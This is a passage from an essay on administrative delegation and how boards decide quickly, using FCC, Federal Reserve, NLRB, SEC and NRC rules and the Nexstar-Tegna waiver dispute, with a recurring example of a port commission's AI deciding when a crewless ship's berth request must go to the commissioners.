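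At the port, the AI can preserve much of the speed without treating the president's word as the commission's. Suppose the AI reports the request on Monday and the president replies that the ship should come in. The AI can tell the president that this reply is not a vote and offer to prepare the notice for a special meeting, which the president can call before Friday. It can also draft a motion and ask the harbour master who would handle the mooring lines and respond to a fire. These steps help the president use powers the office does have. The AI should respond the same way if the president wants the ship turned away.

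A president who is sure of the majority loses little by calling the meeting. One who would rather not call it may be busy or may doubt that the votes are there, and the AI can't reliably tell which. If the commissioners get tired of meeting over individual ships, they can vote to let the president decide such requests, which would give the AI a good reason to follow the president's decisions on them.

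## How far do standing delegations and staff practice reach?

If the port commission voted to let its president admit crewless ships, that vote would be a standing delegation. Anyone drafting a delegation has to settle who gets the power, which matters it covers, what the members keep, who can recall a decision, and whether the recipient can pass the power on. Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, examined 76 US commissions and found that 33 have a statute or rule explicitly allowing them to delegate. They think more commissions delegate in practice.

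### How the FCC delegates

The U.S. Code lets the FCC delegate to a single commissioner, a panel of commissioners, a board of employees or one employee. The commission must do this by published rule or by order. Adopting, changing or withdrawing a delegation takes a majority of the members in office, so a chair can't withdraw one alone. With five members in office, a majority is three votes, whereas two could be enough under the *Flotill* default.

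An employee's delegated decision, like a single commissioner's, stands unless the commission reviews it. Anyone the decision harms may apply for review and must do so before going to court. The application can't rely on a point the employee had no chance to consider. The commission must rule on every application, but it need not give reasons, and the section sets no deadline. A majority that would rather not vote can therefore leave a staff decision in force while the objector waits.

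The commissioners may also take up a staff decision on their own initiative, but only as a commission, so a lone dissenter can't do it. They cannot delegate the power to delegate, or the power to rule on applications for review. The commission's rules make a small exception. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.0.283 Authority delegated*, the head of the Media Bureau, which handles broadcasting, may dismiss such an application if it omits a required statement or breaks the filing rules.

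### The novelty rule

The Media Bureau's chief may perform all of the bureau's functions, apart from a short list that goes to the full commission. The official text, GPO's *§ 0.283 Authority delegated* (2011), puts most rulemaking on that list, along with matters presenting "novel questions of law, fact or policy" that existing precedents and guidelines cannot resolve. FCC's *§ 0.361 Authority delegated* (2015) contains the same clause on novel questions for the consumer bureau.

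A matter must meet both of the clause's conditions. Suppose a radio station wants to use a kind of mast that nobody has built before. The design is a new fact, but if the commission has always asked only whether a mast endangers aircraft, staff can apply that test here. The crewless ship is harder because the port has never decided who must be able to respond to a fire when nobody is aboard.

The FCC's text gives no reason for the clause, but one follows from how delegation works. An employee who applies a precedent is carrying out a choice the members have already made, and anyone can check the result against that precedent, but without one the employee has to make the choice. The Federal Reserve Board gave a similar explanation for its own delegations in the Federal Register (2026), writing that it can respond more efficiently by delegating actions that raise no significant legal, supervisory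 or policy issues.

A rule that new questions must go to the commissioners would send them the crewless ship, even though one short stay costs the port almost nothing and could meet every condition in a delegation like Seattle's. The rule's weakness is that staff are usually the first to judge whether a question is new, which is at issue in the dispute over the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its rival Tegna.

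### Other designs

Congress bars the Federal Reserve Board from delegating rulemaking or decisions that are mainly about monetary and credit policy. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Delegation of Authority* often limit a particular delegated power to cases that raise no new issues. For example, the board's secretary may approve certain reorganisations of savings and loan companies only if the relevant staff and the regional Reserve Bank recommend it, and the case raises no significant policy issue on which the board hasn't expressed its view. Staff who feel sure of the board's view but can't point to where the board expressed it would have to refer the case to the board.

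One board member's vote is enough to make the full board review a delegated action. Anyone the action harms has five days to petition for a review. If the board takes up the case, it has ten days from the action to notify the person who received the decision, who must then stop relying on it until the review ends. Staff may also refer a matter to the board if it is important or complex.

When a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission forces a review of a staff action, the commission's rules of practice normally suspend that action until the commission orders otherwise. At both agencies a single member can bring the question to a vote, though the majority still decides the outcome. That power suits novel matters better than the FCC's arrangement, because a majority that likes the staff's answer has little reason to reopen it.

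Members can use a right to call back a decision only if they know about the decision. Commissioners could hardly read thousands of permits, but an AI could send them a daily list with the unusual ones at the top. If the port's AI issued the crewless ship's permit on Monday and listed it that evening, a commissioner with a right like the one at the Federal Reserve could stop it well before Friday.

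Rules on delegating a power further also vary. At the Federal Reserve, if a decision requires an employee's agreement, that employee can delegate the role to someone in the same division or office. The secretary and the general counsel may act through people they choose.

The members of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, decide as a college and share responsibility for every decision. To handle the volume, the college "empowers" individual commissioners to take defined management or administrative measures in its name. Its rules have allowed commissioners to pass these powers on to senior officials unless the college forbids it.

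The chemicals company AKZO challenged the European Commission's delegation of decisions to individual commissioners after one of them ordered it to submit to an inspection. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (Case 5/85, 1986), the Court of Justice upheld the order because the full Commission remained fully responsible for what the commissioner did in its name, could reserve cases for itself, and could reconsider the delegation. The court also stressed that the delegation covered only management and administration, not decisions of principle. The inspection counted as management because it was a preparatory step.

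*Commission v BASF* (Case C-137/92 P, 1994) concerned a much weightier decision, that makers of the plastic PVC had run a cartel and must pay fines. The commissioners had approved the text in three languages and left the competition commissioner to adopt the Dutch and Italian versions. The text also changed after the vote. The Court of Justice annulled the decision because the Commission had not authenticated it as its own rules required. It held that the commissioners must adopt both the ruling and the reasons for it together, and that afterwards officials may correct only spelling and grammar. An AI that tidies a board's resolutions after a vote would do well to keep to the same limit.

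The European test may help less with the crewless ship. A berth permit looks like routine management, and it becomes a decision of principle only if someone notices that it will set the port's position on crewless shipping. A novelty rule draws attention to that possibility from the start.

### What staff custom can show

Staff also decide many matters that no delegation covers. Feinstein and Nou's *Submerged Independent Agencies* (2022) describes how habit and lack of time can make a civil servant's decision effectively final, even without a legally enforceable delegation. An AI reading an agency's files would find many such decisions and could easily mistake them for the members' policy.

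Suppose the port's clerks have for years issued permits to barges that arrive under tow with nobody aboard, leaving the space for the master's name blank. The AI could learn from this that a blank space doesn't always stop a permit. But a towed barge has a tug's crew beside it, and the commissioners may never have heard of the blank forms. The practice would be stronger evidence if the harbour master had described it in a report and the commissioners had then renewed the permit policy unchanged, though it would still be evidence only about barges.

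Staff may also be following the chair. Legal Theory Blog's *Cavataro & Phillips on Associate Commissioners* (2026) summarises interviews with 24 current and former officials from 15 federal agencies, which support Phillips's earlier count of strong chairs. Where the chair directs the staff, a long-standing staff practice may show only what successive chairs preferred. Staff are still the best people to ask about what happened in earlier cases and why, so an AI should use what they know without counting their habits as votes.

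A formal delegation is stronger than staff practice because the members voted for it, but it too can be poor evidence of what today's members want. In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou found that agency leaders were more willing to delegate when, by the study's measure, their views were closer to those of their civil servants. A delegation may therefore reflect trust between people who have since left. It remains valid until the body withdraws it, but an AI has less reason to extend it to a doubtful case by assuming that the current members trust the staff. Feinstein and Nou suggest giving delegations expiry dates and reviewing them when a new president takes office.

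### When the body loses its quorum

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) oversees union elections and rules on unfair labour practices. It has five seats and a quorum of three. In December 2007 it had four members and was about to lose two. The four delegated all the board's powers to a group of three, one of whom left within days. The group's remaining two members decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months, calling themselves a quorum of the group.

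In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a group exercising the National Labor Relations Board's delegated powers must keep three members to retain them. Justice Stevens reasoned for the majority that the board could otherwise add a third member to a group for one minute and avoid its quorum rule indefinitely. The dissenters replied that the statute lets two members act for a properly created group, and that a vacancy does not impair the remaining members' right to use the board's powers.

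The majority also relied on the board's past practice. The board had usually re-formed a group when a member's term ended, and it had issued no decisions in two earlier periods when it had only two members. This practice was better evidence than a staff habit because the board's members had followed it themselves.

Five other federal appeals courts had accepted the two-member board's decisions, but the D.C. Circuit had held in *Laurel Baye* (2009) that the group's delegated power ends when the board loses its quorum. The Supreme Court agreed with the D.C. Circuit's result but did not adopt its reasoning, and it expressly did not address earlier delegations to staff.

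In *UC Health v. National Labor Relations Board* (2015), the D.C. Circuit considered whether staff could keep using delegated authority after a board lost its quorum. The NLRB had delegated union elections to its regional directors in 1961. In April 2013, when the board had no lawful quorum, a director held an election among a hospital operator's security officers, and the union won. The employer refused to bargain, arguing that the director had no authority. Two of the three judges upheld the election. They reasoned that the quorum rule limited the board's own power to act and that the statute did not address its effect on existing delegations to directors. A director's decision was also never final, because a party could ask the board to review it once the board had a quorum. In 2018 the court accepted the board's view for a second type of election agreement, according to Justia's page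 on *Hospital of Barstow, Inc. v. NLRB* (2018).

The 2015 ruling relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and an employer, Satellite Healthcare, argued that the elections rulings were therefore no longer valid. Three NLRB members rejected that argument in *Satellite Healthcare (Santa Rosa)* (2026), noting that the Supreme Court had left the results of earlier *Chevron* cases in place. However, the board was judging its own delegation, and Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Regional Directors’ Power When Board Lacks Quorum* reported that the company could still challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.

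Public Knowledge's *Is the Federal Communications Commission Out of Commission?* describes two views of what happens to an FCC bureau's power when the commission can no longer act. If the bureau is merely the commission's agent, its power ends. If the statute lets the commission give the bureau independent authority, that authority may continue until someone withdraws it. The first view is close to the Restatement's rule about a principal that loses its capacity.

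Bednar and Phillips list 15 commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. What an agency could still do depended heavily on its own statute and rules:

- The FTC has a rule that passes many of its functions to any remaining commissioner, or to the general counsel if none remains.
- The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, lets a remaining member do little beyond helping the parties settle.
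- The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, read its statute as letting its one remaining member form a quorum.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could continue investigations and file lawsuits, but probably could not open new investigations into systemic discrimination, according to the Revolving Door Project.
- The FEC's statute bars members from delegating their votes on rules, and in October 2026 the agency still could not write any, as Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026) reported.

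The Securities and Exchange Commission has gone further in preparing for vacancies. Its statute sets no quorum, and its rules already let a single commissioner act when the other seats are empty. The SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement* extends that power to matters from which all the other commissioners in office are disqualified.

Bednar and Phillips object to agencies loosening their own quorum rules in this way. They argue that, unless Congress has clearly set a different rule, a quorum should be a majority of all seats, including empty ones, so that a few members can't make decisions that a full commission would reject. But waiting for a quorum can do severe harm. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 and built up a backlog of 3,800 cases.

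If the port commission lost its quorum, its AI could probably go on processing routine permits under an existing delegation. The crewless ship's request would be different because the commissioners couldn't usefully review the visit after the ship had left, whereas the D.C. Circuit found it important that the NLRB could review an election later. A novelty rule would also send the request to commissioners who couldn't vote, so it would have to wait even if the owner lost money.

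### Does the delegation cover an employee's AI?

None of these delegations names software as a recipient. The FCC's statute lists commissioners and employees, and the Federal Reserve's adds Reserve Banks and administrative law judges. An AI is none of these, so neither agency could delegate directly to one under those provisions. An employee may presumably use an AI to check documents or draft a decision. It is less clear what happens when the AI makes the decision and the employee only signs it.

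In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that agency officials may normally delegate decisions to their subordinates, but need affirmative authority from Congress to delegate them to outside bodies. The judges were concerned that outsiders would blur responsibility and might not share the agency's aims. They did not have the same concern about outsiders who gather facts or give advice. A model that a port rents from a software company is not clearly a subordinate or an outside body, but the court's reasoning gives more support for using it to advise than for letting it decide.

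In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to release a taxpayer from interest on a debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge thought this view of decisions no longer suited automated government. Legislators can settle in advance whether a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Australia's Migration Act, for instance, lets a minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own.

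At the port, the commission has delegated berthing agreements to the executive director, the director relies on staff, and the staff rely on the AI. The commissioners may never have approved that last step. If a request meets every written condition, a court might well accept that the AI was only carrying out the director's instructions, since little was left to judge. The crewless ship's request does require judgment, and if the AI issues the permit in seconds, no employee has exercised any. The AI also can't have more power than the director, so it must refer to the commission any question that the director would have to refer.

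The commissioners could remove much of the doubt by voting. They could list the kinds of permit software may issue, name an employee responsible for each, and let any single commissioner recall a permit.

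## Who decides whether a question is new?

A novelty rule depends on staff to recognise a new question. In 2026 this led to a public dispute at the FCC, after staff approved a merger that created the largest group of local television stations in US history.

### The merger and the cap

In August 2025 Nexstar agreed to buy Tegna, which owned 64 full-power stations, for $6.2 billion. An FCC rule barred any company from owning stations that reach more than 39% of US television households. The rule counted only half the households in a market if the station broadcast on UHF frequencies. After the purchase, Nexstar would reach 54.5% of households even with that discount, and nearly 80% without it.

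In 1996 Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" to set the cap at 35%. The commission voted in 2003 to raise it to 45%, and Congress responded in 2004 by changing "35" to "39" in its 1996 instruction. Congress also removed the cap from the FCC's periodic review of ownership rules and gave companies two years to comply if they exceed the cap by buying stations. The FCC can waive the cap if it is still an agency rule, but if Congress wrote it into law, only Congress can lift it.

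The Media Bureau's chief approved the merger on March 19, 2026, and waived the cap without a vote of the three commissioners. The bureau wrote in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that the full commission had already decided that the agency could change the cap, so the agency could waive it like any other rule. A footnote cited a supporter's letter arguing that the legal question was not novel.

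Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, replied in a statement that the bureau cannot act on issues the commission has not decided. She wrote that the commission had never determined whether the cap "can or should be raised or waived". She also argued that a statute sets the cap, which would make the waiver unlawful even if every commissioner had voted for it. Her objection to the bureau's role doesn't depend on that argument, because it concerns who inside the FCC may decide.

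### The chairman's answer

On March 30, Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate committee that oversees the FCC, wrote to Brendan Carr, the FCC's Republican chairman. Carr replied on April 13, and the two letters are published together as *Nexstar—Tegna Transaction Letter* (Carr, 2026).

The senators argued that the merger's size and unresolved legal questions required a full vote, and that a vote after staff had approved the deal might be a formality. They also quoted Carr, who as a commissioner in 2023 had promised not to block a large transaction without a vote, because such decisions "must reflect the will of the Commission". In 2024 he had criticised the Media Bureau for making "new and novel decisions" without the commission's authorisation. The senators asked what "limiting principle" now governed the use of staff decisions.

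Carr answered that the bureau could waive the cap because the commission had treated it as an agency rule in votes in 2013, 2016 and 2017, under chairs of both parties. His limiting principle was that the FCC should follow the statute, its rules and its case law, which doesn't help much when the dispute is over what the case law covers. He added that the FCC had not blocked a large transaction without a vote while he was chairman. This was consistent with the wording of his 2023 promise, but the reason he gave for that promise applies equally to approvals.

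Carr's claim about past practice had better support. Under the Democratic chairman Tom Wheeler, staff approved deals worth $10.5 billion and $17.7 billion. Under the Republican Ajit Pai, the Media Bureau approved three broadcasting mergers worth between $3.1 billion and $4.6 billion. In 2023, under the Democrat Jessica Rosenworcel, the bureau sent an earlier $8.6 billion bid for Tegna to a hearing, which effectively ended the bid. Cruz objected to that use of staff authority too. He objected again in 2024 over the radio company Audacy, and Rosenworcel then put that case to a vote.

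These examples show that staff may decide large cases. The Nexstar case may still have raised a new question, since a merger's size doesn't determine whether existing rules cover it.

### Two readings of the same votes

Carr has the stronger argument that the commission had already decided whether the cap could be raised. In 2016 the commission wrote that it "has the authority to modify the national audience reach cap", and that Congress had not imposed a statutory cap in 2004. It repeated in 2017 that it had this authority. Gomez may still be right that the commission misread the law.

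The FCC had not clearly decided, however, whether anyone could waive the cap for one company. Its 2016 conclusion concerned changes made "in a rulemaking proceeding", in which the agency proposes a rule for everyone and takes public comments. The commission reached it while abolishing the UHF discount, which it restored in 2017. Both votes changed how the FCC counted households, but not the 39% figure.

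The "should" in Gomez's statement is harder for Carr to answer. The FCC's novelty rule covers new questions of fact and policy as well as law, and none of the three votes settled whether a company reaching 54.5% of households would serve the public. The bureau relied heavily on changes since the commission last updated the cap, such as the growth of streaming and local stations' weaker bargaining position against national networks. If those changes were important enough to justify letting the company exceed the cap, the commissioners had a good claim to assess them first.

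A defender of the bureau could point out that every waiver applies a rule to new facts, but on this view staff could still grant waivers that rest on one applicant's unusual circumstances. Other waivers rest on reasons that apply to a whole industry and come close to changing the rule. The Nexstar waiver rested on both kinds of reason. For example, Nexstar had promised more local programming for at least two years, but streaming affects every station owner. The commission had also kept a proceeding on the cap open since 2017, and companies filed comments as recently as August 2025. The open proceeding is fairly strong evidence that the members had not settled the policy.

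### What has happened since

Opponents asked the full commission to review the bureau's order on March 20 and went to court within three days. On July 9, in *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), the D.C. Circuit dismissed their appeals as premature because the commission had not yet ruled on the request for review. It also declined to order the commission to rule. The statute sets no deadline, and the judges did not think a three-month delay was bad enough to justify such an order, particularly since a court in California was already protecting the challengers' interests.

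On April 17, the California court issued an injunction that requires Nexstar to run Tegna's stations separately. The injunction rests on antitrust law and doesn't address the bureau's authority. On August 6, the judge found that Nexstar had violated it through board appointments (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). The Ninth Circuit heard Nexstar's appeal on November 17 (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial is set for early July 2027, according to Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*.

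Also on August 6, the commission voted 2–1 to repeal the cap, with Carr and Olivia Trusty in favour and Gomez against. The FCC (2026) described this as modifying the rule "for the first time in over 20 years". The repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027 (Federal Register, 2026), so Nexstar needs the bureau's waiver until then. Opponents have challenged the repeal in the Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit, as Jacobson (2026) reported in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*.

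The August vote shows that two of the three commissioners shared the bureau's reading of the law. But they voted on the rule, not the waiver, and whether a later matching vote can supply any authority the bureau lacked is a separate issue. The FCC told the D.C. Circuit that it expected to act on the request for review by the end of 2026, but by early December there was no report that it had. More than eight months after the waiver, neither the commissioners nor a court had ruled on whether the bureau could grant it.

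Other challengers have struggled to get the members to review staff decisions. A federal appeals court ordered the full commission to review staff guidance on political ad prices, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold, according to Law360's *Justices Stay 4th Circ. Mandamus In FCC Political Ad Case*. If staff wrongly decide that a question is old, correcting the mistake can take a long time.

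### How broadly to describe a decision

The disagreement between Carr and Gomez is an example of the level-of-generality problem. Someone can describe an earlier decision broadly or narrowly, and both descriptions can be accurate. Here are three ways to describe the commission's votes on the cap:

| What the commission decided | Was Nexstar's waiver a new question? |
|---|---|
| The cap is an agency rule | No, because staff may waive agency rules |
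| The commission may change the cap by rulemaking | Yes, because a waiver is not a rulemaking |
| The commission may change how it counts UHF stations | Yes, because the waiver lets a company exceed 39% |

An employee who chooses the first description gets to decide the case, while under the other two the members decide it. A chair who wants a quick approval also benefits from the broad description. A member who expects to lose may still want a vote, because it puts each commissioner's position on the record and gives opponents a final decision to challenge in court.

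The reasons a body gave for an earlier decision can help show how broadly to describe the question it decided. Always choosing the narrowest description would leave the members to decide everything, since every case differs from earlier ones in some way, and always choosing the broadest would leave them almost nothing. The commission's reasons in 2016 concerned the meaning of the 2004 law, and they apply about as well to a waiver as to a rulemaking, but they don't address whether Nexstar should own so many stations. One request can therefore contain an old question of law and a new question of policy.

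### A test for an AI

The FCC dispute suggests a test that an AI could apply before relying on an earlier decision, but no court has adopted the test.

1. Name the vote relied on.
2. State what it decided.
3. List the differences that a member might think important.
4. Refer the matter to the members if one of them could reasonably dispute the match.

If an AI has to name the vote it relies on, it can't rely on staff habits or its own past outputs. When the Media Bureau granted Nexstar local waivers to own more than two stations in some markets, it cited one of its own waivers from 20 days earlier. Carr had written in 2024 that staff decisions don't set precedent for the commission. An AI needs the requirement to name a vote even more than a bureau does, because it could issue one permit by mistake and then cite it to justify the next hundred.

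The AI should quote the body's own words when stating what a vote decided, because a summary can easily become broader than the original. The commission's 2016 conclusion mentioned a rulemaking proceeding, but the bureau's summary of its position left that out.

To find differences that members might care about, the AI can look at dissents, questions asked in meetings, public objections and open proceedings. Opponents had warned the Media Bureau that the legal question was novel. In 2017 Michael O'Rielly, then a Republican commissioner, had written that the commission lacked authority to change the cap, as Gomez pointed out in her August dissent, also titled *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026). The AI should have to list these differences every time, because Laddha and colleagues found that models rarely mention conflicts between instructions unprompted.

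The last step refers to one member because a test based on the majority would become a forecast of the vote. No member gets a veto, because a member who disputes the match only gets a vote on it, and can lose. The word "reasonably" is meant to stop a hostile member from sending every permit to a meeting. One way to apply it is to ask whether the difference affects something that the earlier decision, or the body's wider policy, was meant to protect.

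The AI still has some power under this test, because it judges which disputes are reasonable. A written record of all four answers would at least let a commissioner see how the AI reached its conclusion and correct it. Before the AI acts, a second model could also write the best objection it can find, although both models may well miss the same problem.

### The crewless ship again

Suppose the port's AI starts with the commission's delegation of berthing agreements to the executive director. The commission voted on that delegation, so it passes the first step. The AI cannot start with the clerks' practice of admitting towed barges with nobody aboard, because the commission never voted on it.

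The text of that delegation could be read broadly, as the commission letting the director admit any insured ship that fits the berth, or more narrowly, as letting the director admit only ships for which the approved form can be completed, including the space for the master's name.

The AI then lists the differences. Nobody aboard can handle the mooring lines or fight a fire. The ship might lose its connection to the control room while moving through the harbour. The harbour master would have to give orders to someone on shore, perhaps in another country. Local mariners may worry about their jobs. The owner is also new to the port and the hull is an unusual shape, but the port deals with new owners every month, and the hull fits the berth.

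A commissioner could reasonably think the fire risk matters, especially beside a fuel barge. One such difference is enough, so the AI should refer the request, attach its four answers, and note that the ship arrives on Friday. It doesn't need to work out whether the commissioners would object. But if a crewed ship were two metres longer than any earlier visitor and still within the berth's limit, the AI could issue the permit, because the commission's rules already cover length.

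If the commissioners admit the first crewless ship with a tug standing by, it may be unclear whether their vote also covers a crewless tanker twice its size. The AI can reduce this uncertainty by asking them to state in the motion how far their decision extends. They might approve crewless ships up to a certain length that carry no dangerous cargo and have a mooring crew on shore. The next request could then be routine, and the commissioners themselves would have decided how broadly their vote applies.

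### Referring too much or too little

Referring a matter takes up the commissioners' time and can hold up a ship. If the port handles 3,000 permits a year and the commission meets 24 times, referring one permit in a hundred adds about one item to each meeting, while referring one in ten adds more than twelve. With that many, the commissioners would probably start approving permits without reading them, and referral would then offer little protection.

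If the AI refers too few questions to the members, it sets policy that none of them chose, and the results can be hard to undo. Nexstar and Tegna completed their merger soon after the bureau approved it, and by April 1 they were telling a court they could not reverse some of the steps they had taken, according to a press report that Gomez cites.

Referring a matter is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong to treat the question as settled, *L* is the loss if it is wrong, and *c* is the loss from referring. If the loss from a mistake is 20 times the loss from a referral, the AI should refer whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. *L* is smaller for a permit that the port can cancel the next day than for a ship that will unload and leave, so the AI can take more risk with the permit.

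Delay is part of *c*, and it is sometimes shorter than people assume. The FCC held its regular March meeting on March 26, one week after the bureau approved the Nexstar merger. The commissioners might have needed more than a week to prepare for a vote, but the companies had already waited seven months since announcing the deal.

The commissioners see every unnecessary referral and can stop such referrals by voting for a wider delegation, but they learn that the AI wrongly treated a new question as old only if an applicant or a neighbour complains. So it makes sense to start with a cautious threshold and have someone outside the permit office regularly check a random sample of the permits that the AI did not refer.

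## How can a body be asked quickly, or approve an act afterwards?

Once the port's AI refers the crewless ship to the commissioners, they have until Friday to answer. Boards have several ways to decide a matter before their next regular meeting, and these differ in how much discussion they allow and in what happens when a member doesn't reply.

### Special meetings

A special meeting gives members the same chance to argue, amend and vote as a regular one, with less warning. For local bodies in California, section 54956 of the Government Code requires at least 24 hours' notice, as Seattle's rules do. Either the presiding officer or a majority of the members can call the meeting, so the majority can hold one even if the chair refuses to call it. The members may take up only the business listed in the notice.

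Section 54956.5 allows an emergency meeting on about an hour's notice to the press, but only if something like a strike or a disaster severely threatens public health or safety. A ship that could berth elsewhere wouldn't qualify.

Federal commissions normally have to announce a meeting a week ahead under the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. A majority of members can shorten the notice period by a recorded vote if the agency's business requires it, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States.

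### Votes in writing

In a notation vote, members vote individually in writing, without a meeting. In the 1970s, each FCC commissioner received a list of pending items and marked each one as approved, disapproved or in need of discussion. If any commissioner asked to discuss an item, it moved to a meeting agenda. Otherwise, it passed or failed once all the lists had come back.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, does most of its business this way. *Voting* (2016), a chapter of the NRC's internal procedures, normally gives commissioners ten business days to vote on a staff paper. They can get five more automatically, except in adjudications. Commissioners who never respond are left out of the count. In urgent cases, the commission doesn't have to wait for an unavailable member once a majority has agreed.

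Members who use a vote sheet can't persuade each other in person, but they can write comments and propose changes on the sheet, which colleagues can support in their own votes. The commission's secretary then drafts a memorandum of the decision, and the members normally have three business days to review it. Staff may act only on the final memorandum, not on individual votes. An AI that saw three approvals arrive by email would therefore still have to wait for the final memorandum, because the terms could change.

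The commission does not always meet its deadlines. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2019 Commission Papers*, the chairman's vote on a final rule about renewing licences for small non-power reactors and similar facilities is dated July 2020, and the commission's voting record is dated September 2024. The commission can also shorten the deadlines. Members usually get 60 business days to vote on a final rule, but the NRC's *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026) cut that to 10 or 15 for 17 listed rules.

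The SEC's version is called seriatim consideration, meaning one member after another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disposition of Commission Business* (2010) lets the chair or the duty officer choose it if a joint discussion seems unnecessary, impracticable or contrary to the needs of the agency's business. The decision isn't final until every member has voted or declined to take part, according to FindLaw's *Disposition of business by seriatim Commission consideration*. Any member can also have the commission discuss the matter together instead. These rules protect a dissenter well, but a member who doesn't answer can delay the decision.

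### When silence counts as consent

In a silence procedure, a proposal takes effect unless a member objects by a deadline. The UN General Assembly adopted one in March 2020, when the pandemic made it impractical to gather 193 delegations. Under decision 74/544, the Assembly's president could circulate a draft decision, which passed if no country objected within a set period of at least 72 hours. The procedure is fast and gives every member a veto, but it also counts a delegation that never opened the document as in favour.

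The NRC had a similar procedure for staff proposals, called negative consent. If the commissioners did nothing within ten days, staff could go ahead. The NRC's *EDO Procedures Manual* (1984) describes it as suitable for matters that commissioners wanted to see before staff acted but that didn't need a formal vote, such as a review of a staff position on an emergency facility at a nuclear plant. Major policy issues went to a meeting instead, so the NRC in 1984 would probably not have used negative consent for a case like the crewless ship.

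In practice, commissioners sometimes responded instead of staying silent. In July 1997, staff circulated a plan to reissue a proposed safety rule for comment. The chairman replied eight days later with "No objection with comments", according to a copy of *Issuance for Public Comment of Proposed Rulemaking Package* (Callan, 1997). In December 2001, a commissioner's office asked for another week on a different paper (McCabe, 2001, *Extension for SECY-01-0207*).

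In October 1997 the commission ordered a review of whether it needed negative consent papers as well as voting and information papers, according to *Commission Procedures* (Hoyle, 1997). The NRC's *Decision Documents* (2016) no longer lists negative consent papers. Under the 2016 rules, a single commissioner can turn an information paper into a vote, but only a majority can pause the staff's work in the meantime, so a lone objector's vote can come after the staff have acted.

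Silence is weaker evidence of consent when members are less likely to read their notices. Suppose three of five commissioners would oppose a permit, one objection is enough to stop it, and each of the three reads the notice in time with probability *q*. If their chances are independent, the permit passes against the majority's wishes with probability (1 − *q*)³, which is about 3% if *q* is 0.7 and 22% if *q* is 0.4. An AI can easily send forty notices a week, which would lower *q*. Requiring three written yes votes avoids the problem but means waiting for them.

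### The duty officer

The SEC also designates one commissioner as duty officer, who can act for the commission without waiting for the others. Under FindLaw's *Disposition of business by exercise of authority delegated to individual Commissioner*, the duty officer's act counts as the commission's own, whether or not the members affirm it, until the commission directs otherwise. The usual rules for reviewing delegated decisions, which let one member force a review, don't apply. A duty officer can't make general rules, because by statute the SEC can't delegate that power.

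Like chair's action in English schools, this depends on a power granted in advance. The duty officer's act is valid without the members' later approval, and the officer doesn't have to guess what they would say. But the other members have no say until afterwards, and if the act stands until a majority reverses it, a tied vote leaves it in place.

| Procedure | Time allowed | A member who doesn't respond | What one objector can do |
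|---|---|---|---|
| Special meeting (Seattle) | 24 hours' notice | Adds no yes vote | Argue and vote no |
| Notation vote (FCC, 1970s) | None stated | Holds up the item | Send it to a meeting |
| Notation vote (NRC) | 10 business days | Drops out of the count | Vote no and propose changes |
| Seriatim vote (SEC) | None stated | Holds up the item | Send it to joint discussion |
| Silence procedure (UN, 2020) | At least 72 hours | Counts as consenting | Block it |
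| Negative consent (NRC, 1984) | 10 days | Counts as consenting | Send in a contrary view |
| Duty officer (SEC) | None needed | Has no effect | Ask colleagues to reverse it |

### Is an AI that polls the members an intermediary?

Many local bodies can't use most of these procedures, because open-meeting laws require their members to decide in public. California's Brown Act, one of the stricter examples, bars a majority of members from using a series of communications outside a proper meeting, "directly or through intermediaries", to discuss, deliberate or take action on the body's business (Government Code section 54952.2, in the text published by Counsel Stack). The California Attorney General (2023) explains that courts generally read the parallel law for state boards the same way.

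The attorney general's office has described two patterns that can break the rule, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *Asked and Answered* (2009). In a chain, one member talks to a second, who talks to a third. In a wheel, one go-between contacts each member in turn. In *Stockton Newspapers v. Redevelopment Agency* (1985), the plaintiff alleged a wheel in which members used one-to-one phone calls with their lawyer to agree on a property transfer. A California appeals court held that such calls would violate the Act.

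An AI that emails five commissioners to ask whether they would admit the ship is in much the same position as that lawyer. The statute doesn't mention software, but it covers communications "of any kind". Failing to reach a majority wouldn't help either. Crafton Hills College's *Brown Act and Teleconferencing* (2015) explains that a 2008 amendment overruled part of an earlier court decision, so the ban also covers working towards agreement.

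As an exception, the same section lets an employee or official speak with members separately to answer questions or give information, as long as they don't pass on what other members think. Staff could presumably use an AI to send every commissioner the same fact sheet and answer each one's questions, but they couldn't have it tell the fourth commissioner that three colleagues are in favour.

A California port would probably be breaking the law if its AI privately asked each commissioner for a yes or no, told none of them the others' answers, and issued the permit after three yeses. This case is less clear because the AI relays nothing between members. But the exception covers only informing members, not collecting their decisions, and section 54952.6 defines "action taken" to include a majority's collective promise to decide a certain way.

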